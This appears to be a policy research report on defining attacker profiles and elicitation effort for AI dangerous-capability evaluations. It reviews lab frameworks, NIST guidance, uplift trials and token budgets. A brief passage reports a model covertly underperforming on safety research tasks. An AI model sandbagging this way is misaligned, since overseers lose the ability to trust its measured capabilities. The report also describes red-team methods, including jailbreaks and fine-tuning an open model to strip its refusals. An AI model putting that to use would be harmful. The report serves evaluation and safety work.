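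OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its forthcoming Astra model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). For biological and chemical weapons, the framework's main attacker is a "novice", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That could describe a second-year chemistry student or a laboratory technician with twenty years of experience. For cyberattacks, Zhang found only "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers".

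Google DeepMind's policy of September 2025 refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks. It adds that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be as good at stealing models as the groups in RAND's OC3 class. The policy sensibly distinguishes people who misuse a model from those who steal it, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because a weak attacker can use a model that someone stronger has stolen and leaked, just as amateur hackers use tools that states built.

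Meta's April 2026 policy describes several levels of CBRN attacker, from "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" up to "a group with extensive resources". The order is clear enough, but the labels don't show where one level ends and the next begins.

### What NIST asks developers to write down

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a more systematic approach. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is the second public draft of a set of voluntary guidelines from what was then the US AI Safety Institute. NIST took comments on the draft until March 2025.

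NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile covers the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. One ability can need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a government might both want a model that finds software vulnerabilities, but they would use it differently.

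For biological and chemical misuse, NIST separates states from other actors and suggests three examples of the latter:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possibly access to suitable facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant part of biology
- a lone actor or small group with harmful intentions but little expertise and few resources.

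Developers can then assess each actor's scientific skill, time, and ability to get materials and to obtain and use AI models. Detailed profiles are mainly for models that might extend what malicious actors can already do. For other models, simpler comparisons with existing ones are usually enough.

The attacker profiles are supposed to affect how tests are designed. In an uplift trial, the volunteers' expertise should match the attacker's, and their time should match too if the trial is meant to represent malicious use. NIST accepts that developers often can't reproduce an attacker's resources, and that imitating an attacker too faithfully may be dangerous or unethical. If a red team has less time or skill than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access or an easier task, which is much the same purpose the Pentagon's white cards serve.

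However, the draft doesn't define levels for factors such as an attacker's "available time", so one developer could assume a weekend and another a year.

### Six attributes with grades

Zhang proposes an actor profile with six attributes, most of them graded from 1 to 5.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI (S) | Basic: prompts through existing interfaces | Intermediate: runs and controls own models | Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models | Expert: alters a model's weights | Pioneer: goes beyond what the field thought possible |
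| Prior domain knowledge (P) | Uninformed: no relevant knowledge | Aware: knows the concepts and can follow a protocol | Educated: has some specific expertise and can plan | Skilled: works and solves problems alone | Authoritative: has intuitive mastery and innovates |
| Organisational capacity (C) | Siloed: one person or a cluster of two to four | Group: about 4–12 people, informal leader | Specialised: 12–30 people with defined roles | Structured: 30–100 people under central command | Institutional: 100 or more, with formal knowledge management |
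| Operational infrastructure (I) | General: publicly available resources | Privileged: restricted or institutional access | Dedicated: purpose-built and under own control | Extensive: large, lasting facilities | (no fifth tier) |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

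Some of the grades are based on data. The money tiers draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in F3. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million making the nerve agent sarin, which puts it in F5. These grades measure an attacker's means, which are a poor guide to how many people the attacker could kill, as the September 11 attacks show.

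The time tiers have a weaker basis. Zhang combines 272 American terrorism cases with data on how long hackers stay in a network before someone notices them (a median of 14 days in 2025). The terrorism figures cover preparation before an attack, while the hacking figures start after the break-in. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both as rough guides.

The scheme is useful for finding gaps in existing policies. Magic's attacker gets T4 for having three months and probably C1 for working alone, and the $1 million budget is exactly on the line between F3 and F4. Magic doesn't specify the attacker's infrastructure or skill with AI. Anthropic's team has millions of dollars, which puts it in F4 or F5, and its recent PhDs suggest P3 or P4, but the other four grades are blank. A developer using this scheme would have to fill in the missing grades or leave them visibly blank.

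### Grading a gang of five

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a criminal group of five people who want money quickly. The group has an informal leader, buys ready-made hacking tools, and rents its infrastructure. It has moderate funds but knows little about its targets. Zhang codes it as [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2].

Because this gang has money and tools, a model would probably help it most by filling gaps in its knowledge, such as how a particular target works or what a vulnerability allows. Zhang therefore suggests measuring, over several sessions in a row, whether the model speeds up research on targets.

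The other example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, a shared university laboratory, several months to spare and almost no money, coded as [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4]. This person already knows the science, so evaluators should instead test whether the model helps with planning, using volunteers with PhD-level expertise.

The reasoning is good, but two of the gang's grades don't match the scheme's definitions. Zhang describes the gang as having "intermediate technical fluency with AI systems", which is S2, but grades it S3 (Advanced), the level for people who build automated workflows around models. Zhang also grades the gang's infrastructure I3, which is for attackers who own and control their infrastructure, so that no third party can take it away. But the gang rents its infrastructure, and Zhang's text puts resources that an intermediary can revoke in I2 and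 commercially available computing power in I1.

The researcher has the same problem. Zhang grades the researcher S2, which is for people who run their own models, but someone with "minimal experience" of AI beyond ordinary consumer interfaces belongs in S1.

Three of the twelve grades look wrong, and the person who assigned them also designed the scale. All three rate the attacker too high, which is the safer mistake because it leads to a harder test. A developer that grades its own adversary has a reason to rate it too low, since that leads to an easier test.

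These examples suggest that raters may disagree, but Zhang did not measure agreement between them. Zhang did check the scheme against a published list of conditions for a good classification, but did so alone. A proper trial would give several people the same written descriptions, have them grade each attacker separately, and compare their answers. If two raters agreed on each of the six attributes 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would produce the same complete profile only 26% of the time. With 90% agreement on each attribute, that would rise to 53%.

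Zhang cites a warning from finance, where six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance performance often disagree, with correlations between their ratings from 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes they assess account for 38% of the disagreement. A common list of attributes could remove that part, but the agencies would still disagree about how to measure and weight each attribute. Zhang has supplied such a list for attackers, but getting people to apply it in the same way is harder.

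Some of this would be easy to improve. The scheme already allows ranges, so a rater who can't decide could write S2–S3. The definitions could include rulings on unclear cases, such as how to classify rented servers. They could also remove overlaps, such as the one that currently puts a group of exactly four people in both C1 and C2. Giving doubtful cases the higher grade would make the remaining disagreements less dangerous.

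### One ladder or a profile?

A single ranking of attackers, such as the Defense Science Board's six tiers, is very useful for writing rules. A regulator can require a test against Tier III, and everyone understands that a good result also covers Tiers I and II.

The drawback of a ladder is that it hides attackers who are strong in one resource and weak in another. If we add up Zhang's grades, the researcher scores 13 and the gang 15. Adding grades is crude, but placing both attackers in the middle of a ladder as "moderately capable" does something similar. An evaluator who worked from that label might recruit volunteers with moderate knowledge of biology and moderate funds, and would learn little about either attacker.

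Profiles avoid this problem but are awkward to use in rules because many of them can't be ranked against each other. The researcher has more knowledge and time, while the gang has more people, money and equipment, so a reassuring result against one is little evidence about the other. Such a result carries over only to attackers who are no stronger on any of the six attributes. The scheme allows 12,500 profiles, and a test against the gang would cover 216 of them. Many of the rest are implausible, but the gap in coverage is still large.

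An evaluator could cover both attackers by testing against an imaginary one with the higher grade on each attribute, [S3, P3, C2, I3, F3, T4]. A reassuring result would then apply to both the gang and the researcher, but a worrying one would be harder to interpret because it might depend on a combination of money and expertise that neither has.

The best compromise is probably a short list of standard attackers, each with all six grades filled in and its own rule. NIST's three non-state examples would be a reasonable start. Regulators would have something simple to refer to, and testers would still know what kind of person to imitate.

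Even a complete profile leaves out how willing an attacker is to cause harm and how many such attackers there are, both of which are on NIST's list. Zhang grades only an attacker's means. The number of attackers matters a great deal when comparing novices with experts, because a little help to a very large group of novices could be more dangerous than a lot of help to a few experts.

### Starting tier and resulting tier

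A deeper problem with applying defence scales to AI is that they treat the attacker's tier as fixed. In a defence test, someone decides that the enemy is, for example, an advanced state, and the red team plays that enemy as well as it can throughout. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the model may raise the attacker's tier, and evaluators want to know by how much.

A phrase like "tested for expert-level misuse" is ambiguous. It might mean that experts used the model, or that novices used it and evaluators checked whether they could then work like experts. The first test could show no benefit from the model, because the experts already knew what it told them, while the second showed that it made novices dangerously capable. A report has to state separately the tier attackers start at, the tier they reach with the model, and the baseline, meaning the tools they would have had without it.

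Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons now includes an attacker, a result and a baseline. The attacker starts as the well-funded team with recent PhDs. The result is that the team can do work that would otherwise require one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must also be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

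OpenAI's threshold has the same structure at a lower level. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level if, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, it gives novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes two ways OpenAI thought people might misuse its ChatGPT Agent. Novices could learn to make or use dangerous biological materials, and experts could create or modify them more easily, which a test of novices wouldn't measure.

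Meta's cyber wording describes a clear result: finding things that would take human expert teams a month or more, for much less money or time. It doesn't specify whether the person using the model starts as a novice or as a member of such a team.

The fixed dates in the baselines are useful because a developer that compared each model only with the one before it could miss the danger of many small improvements added together. But a fixed date makes uplift trials harder to interpret. A control group that uses the internet in 2026 has better tools than anyone had in 2021, so the trial may find less uplift than a comparison with the policy's baseline would.

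An uplift ratio also doesn't show which tier a person ends up in. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, which Zhang summarises, novices with several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. People who start with very low scores can improve fourfold and still be far from expert, while an expert who improves by a tenth might be able to finish a project that had been stuck for years.

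Models also raise some of an attacker's attributes more than others. A model can supply knowledge, and it may do work that would otherwise need more people or more time. It can't supply a laboratory, but NIST notes that it might help someone work out the minimum equipment they need or find a substitute for a material they can't get. If a model improved the gang's knowledge from P2 to P4, the gang would still have five members and the same budget. The resulting profile should therefore list all six attributes, not just the one that changed.

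NIST describes three ways a model could increase the harm from cyberattacks, and each needs a different comparison. Automation lets attackers do more of what they already do, so the number of attacks rises but the attackers' tier may not change. Attainment lets attackers use better techniques or succeed more often, which can move them up a tier. Accessibility lets people carry out attacks that they could not have carried out before. A test that measures only changes of tier would miss much of the harm from automation.

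Zhang's scheme mostly describes attackers before they use AI. It correctly defines prior knowledge as what the attacker knows without AI, but its time tiers are ambiguous because Zhang added the shortest ones partly to allow for attacks that AI has sped up. T2 could therefore mean an attacker who gives up after a week, or one whose attack would have taken three months without the model. The starting profile should include the time an attacker is willing to spend, while the time the attack takes with the model should be reported as a result.

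### The case against standard profiles

One objection to using the same attacker profiles for all developers is that they worry about different attackers. A company that releases its models' weights for anyone to download can't remove a user or add a filter later, so it faces threats that a company with a closed service can partly control.

Zhang replies that developers can share a vocabulary without agreeing about threats. Two developers could grade their attackers on the same scale, find that they have chosen different ones, and argue about the choice. At present they may appear to measure the same risk when they don't. I think this reply justifies a shared scale but doesn't settle the choice of attacker, because a developer could precisely describe a weak attacker and then pass its own test. A precise description would at least make that choice easy to criticise, if the developer published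 it before getting the results.

A more serious worry is that good profiles could help attackers. NIST thinks developers can usually publish their general method, broad categories of actor and the attributes they assess. It advises more care in publishing detailed profiles and scenarios, risk estimates, specific pathogens and routes to a weapon.

Six grades reveal very little of this. [P3, F1] doesn't name a pathogen or explain how to grow one. The risk increases when a developer also publishes a result, because the public then learns that someone with certain means succeeded at a harmful task. NIST counts the perceived difficulty of making a weapon as one of the barriers, and a published success would lower it. So developers could publish the profiles and give the more dangerous results only to governments and trusted reviewers. Zhang also accepts that a public registry of profiles and results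 would need some redactions.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers lack the information to know whether their profiles resemble real attackers, so sorting the profiles into neat grades could make guesses look like knowledge. There have been few chemical and biological attacks, and NIST lists the shortage of historical data as an obstacle even to estimating the existing risk. Zhang's evidence comes mostly from ordinary terrorism and computer crime, and is scarcest for the richest attackers.

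A profile can still be useful as a test condition. A test against [S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4] provides evidence about people with those means, whether or not any of them intends harm. Engineers can likewise test a bridge with a 40-tonne load without knowing which lorries will cross it. But the test can't tell the developer whether it chose the right profile.

Governments are better placed to make that choice. NIST's draft suggests that US agencies could give developers suitable profiles, and developers could contribute what they know about their models. A common scale would make this easier, because an agency could ask a company to test against a particular set of grades without revealing which group it had in mind or how it knew about that group.

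## How much effort must an evaluation spend to match a given attacker?

Once evaluators have named an attacker, they must work at least as hard on the model as that attacker would. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must, when they test for severe risks, at least match the elicitation abilities of whoever might misuse the model in the scenario they are assessing. Under its policy, as Zhang quotes it, OpenAI aims to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors".

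### What each method costs

Evaluators can get better performance from a model by writing better prompts, letting it try again, giving it tools, letting it work for longer, or training it further. Zhang suggests choosing among these methods by the attacker's skill with AI. A test simulating a beginner might use only jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals. A test simulating an expert could add fine-tuning, systematic prompt optimisation and scaffolding. Evaluators would register their choice beforehand, so that they couldn't switch to weaker methods without anyone noticing.

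Money matters as well as skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives prices for long runs on hacking tasks. For further training, the best public figure comes from OpenAI researchers. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with a budget of at least $1 million. With those figures, the methods line up roughly like this:

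| Method | What it takes | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | A subscription at $20–$100 a month | Anyone |
| Repeated attempts | About $10 for each long run on a hacking task | Almost anyone, if failed attempts do no harm |
| Tools and scaffolding | Programming skill and time | A competent programmer |
| Longer reasoning | Usually less than $100 a run | A competent programmer with a few hundred dollars |
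| Removing refusals | The model's weights and some training skill, or a copy that someone else has altered | Anyone who can run a downloaded model |
| Training on a dangerous subject | $1 million or more, specialist data and machine-learning experts | A state, a large company or an unusually skilled and wealthy group |

Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. An attacker who doesn't know how to train a model can download one that no longer refuses. An evaluation may therefore need to describe two people, the one who improves the model and the one who uses it.

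### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a harmful task each time it tries. The chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about an 87% chance in a hundred. At AISI's average price of about $10 a run, five attempts cost $50 and a hundred cost $1,000, which is barely above Zhang's lowest money tier. Nearly all attackers could afford a hundred attempts, so an evaluator who stops at five needs a reason other than money.

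The risk of getting caught can limit how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt on a live network has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance of ending the operation because a defender notices. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%, however many attempts they plan to make. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded copy of a program can try thousands of times without this risk.

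The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. But an average success rate of 2% can come from tasks with very different success rates. If the model has a 4% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 49% of them, not the 87% the formula predicts. If it always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts add nothing. Evaluators should therefore repeat each task and look at its results separately, because applying the formula to the average can badly overstate how much repeated attempts help.

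Finally, the attacker has to recognise success. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, but a novice with a hundred recipes for growing a pathogen needs a laboratory to find out which one is right, and each test there takes time and materials.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much feedback helps models that can submit repeated answers to the same question. Some models were told whether each answer was correct, while others were told only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, the extra submissions added 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. Even the 9-point gain is generous, because the researchers gave credit if any answer was correct, whether or not the model could have picked it out.

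Wallace and colleagues had a model answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, which requires no outside check, but its scores did not improve. Allowing a large number of attempts is therefore realistic for many cyberattacks but much less realistic for biology, unless the attacker can test the answers.

#### How many runs does the evaluator need?

Evaluators often want a single capability level instead of a list of success rates. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests finding the hardest tasks that a model completes at a preset rate, such as 10%. The right rate depends on how many times the attacker can try. An attacker with five attempts needs a success rate of about 13% per attempt to have an even chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a hundred attempts needs only 0.7%. A 10% threshold suits an attacker with about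 seven attempts and would understate the risk from anyone with more.

Low rates are also hard to measure. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times in each condition, which is enough to compare models over a whole benchmark. But if a model fails one task all five times, its true success rate on that task could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.7%, an evaluator would need about 430 failures in a row. At $10 per run, that would cost $4,300 for one task, or roughly $300,000 for the 71 short hacking tasks in their study. A large developer could easily pay that for the tasks that worry it most, but a small outside tester might not be able to.

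### Longer runs

For its March 2026 study, AISI worked with the red-teaming company Irregular. Each tested models released through November 2025 on its own unpublished hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response. Both condensed the record of earlier work during each run because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

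Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, and some of Irregular's hardest tasks approached $100.

Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding around 5.4 points. Early doublings require relatively few extra tokens, but there is no natural point at which to stop.

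Irregular proposes using cost per success as a guide, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is so small that almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as more money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the budget at which it is lowest. That budget seems good for representing a criminal gang, which wants to make money and can choose another victim. A spy agency that needs one particular target would keep spending well past that point, so the evaluator should too.

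McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later found that all ten models they compared on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even that budget gave only a lower bound on the models' capability. They recommend publishing the success rate at many budgets, since each budget is informative about attackers with similar resources. A reader who disagrees with the developer's choice of attacker can then look up the success rate at a different attacker's budget.

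If an evaluation's token budget is too small, it will first miss a model's ability to complete the hardest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably complete hacking tasks about 40 minutes long, and raising the limit to 50 million increased that to about 4 hours.

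Longer runs don't always help. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, but doubling its limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that Cybench scores rose with spending, but on a test of defensive security work the best model spent less than some weaker models. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, medical conversations gained almost nothing beyond 16,000 tokens.

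AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. This fits most of the results and is a reason to doubt that a biology question needs 50 million tokens. Longer biology tasks might still need that many if the model has software to test its designs.

Evaluators also have to decide how to divide the money among attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed budget on a benchmark of command-line tasks into ten separate attempts, the average success rate rose from 66% to 72%. Opus 4.6 did worse with the split budget because it made better use of one long run. A test plan that specifies ten attempts could therefore understate a model's ability if each attempt is too short.

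AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on its longest narrow hacking tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget can't reveal much on tasks that models already complete this reliably, so the evaluators need harder ones.

### Training a model to be dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They set out to imitate a technically skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, who could train an existing model further but could not build one of the same quality from scratch.

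On Zhang's scale, that is S4 for skill with AI and F4 for money. The description omits the number of people and the time available, but it is still far more specific than most. In its review of the method, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had asked OpenAI to state what computing power, expertise and data it assumed a low-resource attacker would have.

The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing the desired kind of answer. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused them. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

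The biology version learned to search the web while it worked. Its training data included public and internal biology datasets and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by OpenAI's o3 model for it to find. The hacking version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the estimated expert score of 20%. The trained version remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold for biology, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the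 trained gpt-oss was below it too.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Those are among the cheaper steps, so an attacker with much less than $1 million might get most of the benefit. Reporting only the final score would have hidden this, but Wallace and colleagues also reported results for a version with only its refusals removed, which are more informative about ordinary attackers.

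Training barely improved the model's hacking. The gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and without hints no version completed any of five simulated network attacks. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate, although a caption in the paper gives the target as 50%. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts offline, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably would not.

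"Worst-case" is a slightly generous description of the study. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and restoring biology documents removed from the original training data might have helped. METR also notes that OpenAI's description of the attacker excluded people with few resources who might use a version of the model that a biology start-up had extensively retrained for honest reasons and published.

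The result also reflects only the methods of August 2025, but the weights will stay public indefinitely. In August, OpenAI's researchers judged every model they had evaluated to be meaningfully below the High threshold for hacking. By December, the company expected its upcoming models to pose a high risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Those are different models, so the change doesn't make gpt-oss dangerous. But future attackers can use newer models to produce training data for gpt-oss or write better software around it.

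### Dollar budgets go out of date

A tier that gives an attacker $1,000 represents a stronger attacker every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, $1,000 buys roughly what $13,000 bought one year earlier or $169,000 bought two years earlier. In two years, an attacker at the bottom of Zhang's second money tier could do AI work that once required a budget well inside the third. A six-month-old test would understate the attacker's buying power by a factor of about 3.6.

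Multiplying every test budget by 13 would be too crude a correction. Some of the fall in price presumably comes from newer models that reach the old score more cheaply, and those models should have their own evaluations. The adjustment matters more for open weights, because cheaper hardware and better software help the attacker directly, whereas a company that sells access to a closed model controls its price. The adjustment applies only to AI spending, since the prices of fermenters and rented laboratories aren't falling 13-fold each year.

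*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes tracking the cost of attacks the way statisticians track inflation. Its "basket of cyber goods" is a set of typical attacks, such as phishing and ransomware, and evaluators would measure how much AI reduces the cost of each stage. To choose the attacks, the paper draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

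Such a basket could show when a tier needs revising. If an attack that used to cost $50,000 now costs $5,000, evaluators should start including it in tests for attackers with smaller budgets. Some of the costs are hard to observe, and the researchers relied partly on experts' estimates, but a rough index that is kept up to date is still better than a precise dollar limit set two years ago. In the meantime, evaluators should report each budget with its date, the number of tokens it bought and the number of attempts it covered.

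### People who stand in for the attacker

An evaluator can buy as many tokens as an attacker, but has to find people with similar skills. Subject knowledge is the easiest skill to match, because evaluators can recruit undergraduates or people with PhDs. Skill at using AI is easier to overlook. An excellent virologist who has never used an AI agent may get less help from one than a mediocre biologist who uses it every day.

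Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance how familiar participants should be with the model, what tools they get, and whether they can learn over several sessions. Zhang adds that people spend the start of a session getting used to the set-up, so a short trial may underestimate what an attacker with months to spare could do. Zhang also suggests giving participants the steps the attacker could already do alone. The trial can then measure how much the model helps with the remaining steps, and a volunteer who gets stuck early doesn't spoil the result.

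The choice of task can matter more than the choice of people. In Scale AI's March 2026 trial, novices were about four times as accurate with AI on tasks that tested biosecurity knowledge. A randomised trial published the same year, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead had 153 novices work in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from DNA. The main sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the people with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those with the internet alone (about five).

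So few people finished that we can conclude very little from the difference between the groups. Pooling the individual tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement with AI (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). That range excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but it still includes a considerable benefit.

The results of the two trials are compatible. AI made novices much better at answering questions, but that wasn't enough to get them through the laboratory work. For an attacker who is new to biology, the laboratory trial is the better guide. The knowledge trial may be more relevant to someone with good practical skills, such as a laboratory technician who lacks the theory. Both trials used models from 2025, so neither shows what novices could do with the much stronger models available now.

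Nobody can run a large laboratory trial for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting the uplift of new models from their scores. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is worryingly high. This could save a lot of time, but it will stop working when models reach the top of the benchmarks, because predicted uplift can't rise further even if the danger does.

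They also propose a test for the harmless tasks that researchers substitute for dangerous ones. Performance on a substitute should explain more than, say, a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That is a low bar for a decision about mass harm, since almost three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained.

### Attackers stronger than any evaluator

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can outdo states, but they say this may not always matter, because a capable state might find it easier to pursue its goal directly than to put great effort into getting help from a model. That holds only while models offer little that the state can't already do as easily without them. That may no longer be true for hacking, given that OpenAI could not rule out critical capabilities in its Astra model in August 2026.

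Evaluators can add a safety margin by giving themselves more of some resource than the attacker would have. Tokens are the easiest resource to increase. On AISI's illustrative curve, a run with a thousand times the budget, or about ten more doublings, would gain about 54 percentage points and cost around $10,000. Nobody has shown that the gain per doubling stays constant that far, but a developer could afford to test this on a few important tasks, and could probably match what a state would spend on running a model for them.

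An evaluator could match a state's token budget more easily than its other advantages. A state weapons programme may have unpublished experimental data, experienced specialists and facilities for testing the model's suggestions, and extra tokens are a poor substitute for any of these.

Evaluators could also extrapolate from cheaper tests. AISI is developing ways to predict the results of very expensive runs from shorter ones. This should work reasonably well if the attacker does more of what the evaluator did, but it would not work for an attacker who trains the model on secret data. It can fail even for ordinary runs. Before November 2025, many models stopped improving early in a run, so a forecast from their results would have missed how much their successors gained from larger budgets.

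Government testers are the best option for imitating attackers whose methods are secret. They can see classified intelligence, and they may be able to borrow people who have done similar work for their own state. Developers already give AISI access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But defence red teams have the same advantages in intelligence and staff and still can't fully imitate the strongest states, so an evaluation run by a government doesn't necessarily match a state-level attacker.

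For some attackers, then, the accurate result will be that nobody has tested the model at their level. A developer can still act on that result by assuming the attacker would succeed and focusing on stopping the attacker from getting the model.

### What a named tier adds

A named tier lets a reader ask whether the testers used enough tokens, made enough attempts, trained the model if the attacker could have, and recruited suitable people. It also gives the testers a reasonable point at which to stop.

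But a tier sets only how much testers spend, not how well they spend it. The two teams that tested GPT-4 Turbo on memory errors got very different results, yet either attempt might have met the requirements of a tier defined by money and time. The most practical check is to give another team the same model, budget and description of the attacker. If the second team gets much further, the first result mostly reflected how well the first team tested. Even two good teams could miss an ability if the model holds back. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did this on some safety research.

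## How do defence testers fix the scope of a test and the team's access?

Two red teams with equal skill and money will get different results if one is allowed to attack a whole system and the other only part of it. The Pentagon uses a written plan to set what a team may attack and what help it gets. Officials usually start the plan at least nine months before the test.

The *DoD Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (February 2025) contains DOT&E's current rules for operational tests, which check whether a system works when its users operate it. The Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force (OPTEVFOR) applies these rules through a detailed manual, the *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025).

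DOT&E meant the guidebook as a stopgap until the Pentagon published joint guidance that also covered developmental tests, which engineers run while building a system. Officials showed in a June 2023 webinar for CSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, how developmental and operational tests would fit together, but OPTEVFOR still called the joint guidance "forthcoming" in October 2025. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect in February 2026, covers only developmental tests and doesn't replace operational ones. The joint guidance had apparently not appeared by March 2026, so the guidebook was probably still in force.

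### Choosing what to attack

*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) uses an invented Emergency Enterprise System to show Pentagon staff how to scope a test. Dispatchers use the system to track emergency vehicles, communicate with them and manage the emergency response. It has a central cloud hub, a gateway that exchanges data with the vehicles, and dispatcher terminals.

The planners start with these missions and work out which parts and data each one depends on, such as the vehicles' locations. They then read intelligence about likely attackers and list every route into the system. They give each route two scores, one for how feasible the attack is and one for how good the enemy is at that kind of attack.

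| Way in | Feasibility (1–5) | Enemy's ability (1–5) | Reason for the feasibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a vehicle's internal network to the gateway | 4 | 5 | The network can't check who sent a message, but the attacker needs physical access or a sophisticated remote method |
| Through a USB port on a terminal | 1 | 4 | Staff have disabled the ports and filled them with epoxy |
| Through the gateway's supplier | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have shown that such attacks work |
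| Through the terminals' supplier | 5 | 5 | Test agencies have shown that such attacks work |

The scores show which attacks a narrow test would miss. The two highest-scoring attacks both run through suppliers, whose computers a red team would normally have no right to attack. If the planners limited the test to the government's equipment, they would exclude both. The USB score also depends on the epoxy being in place. One replacement terminal with a working port would make that score wrong, so someone should check the terminals.

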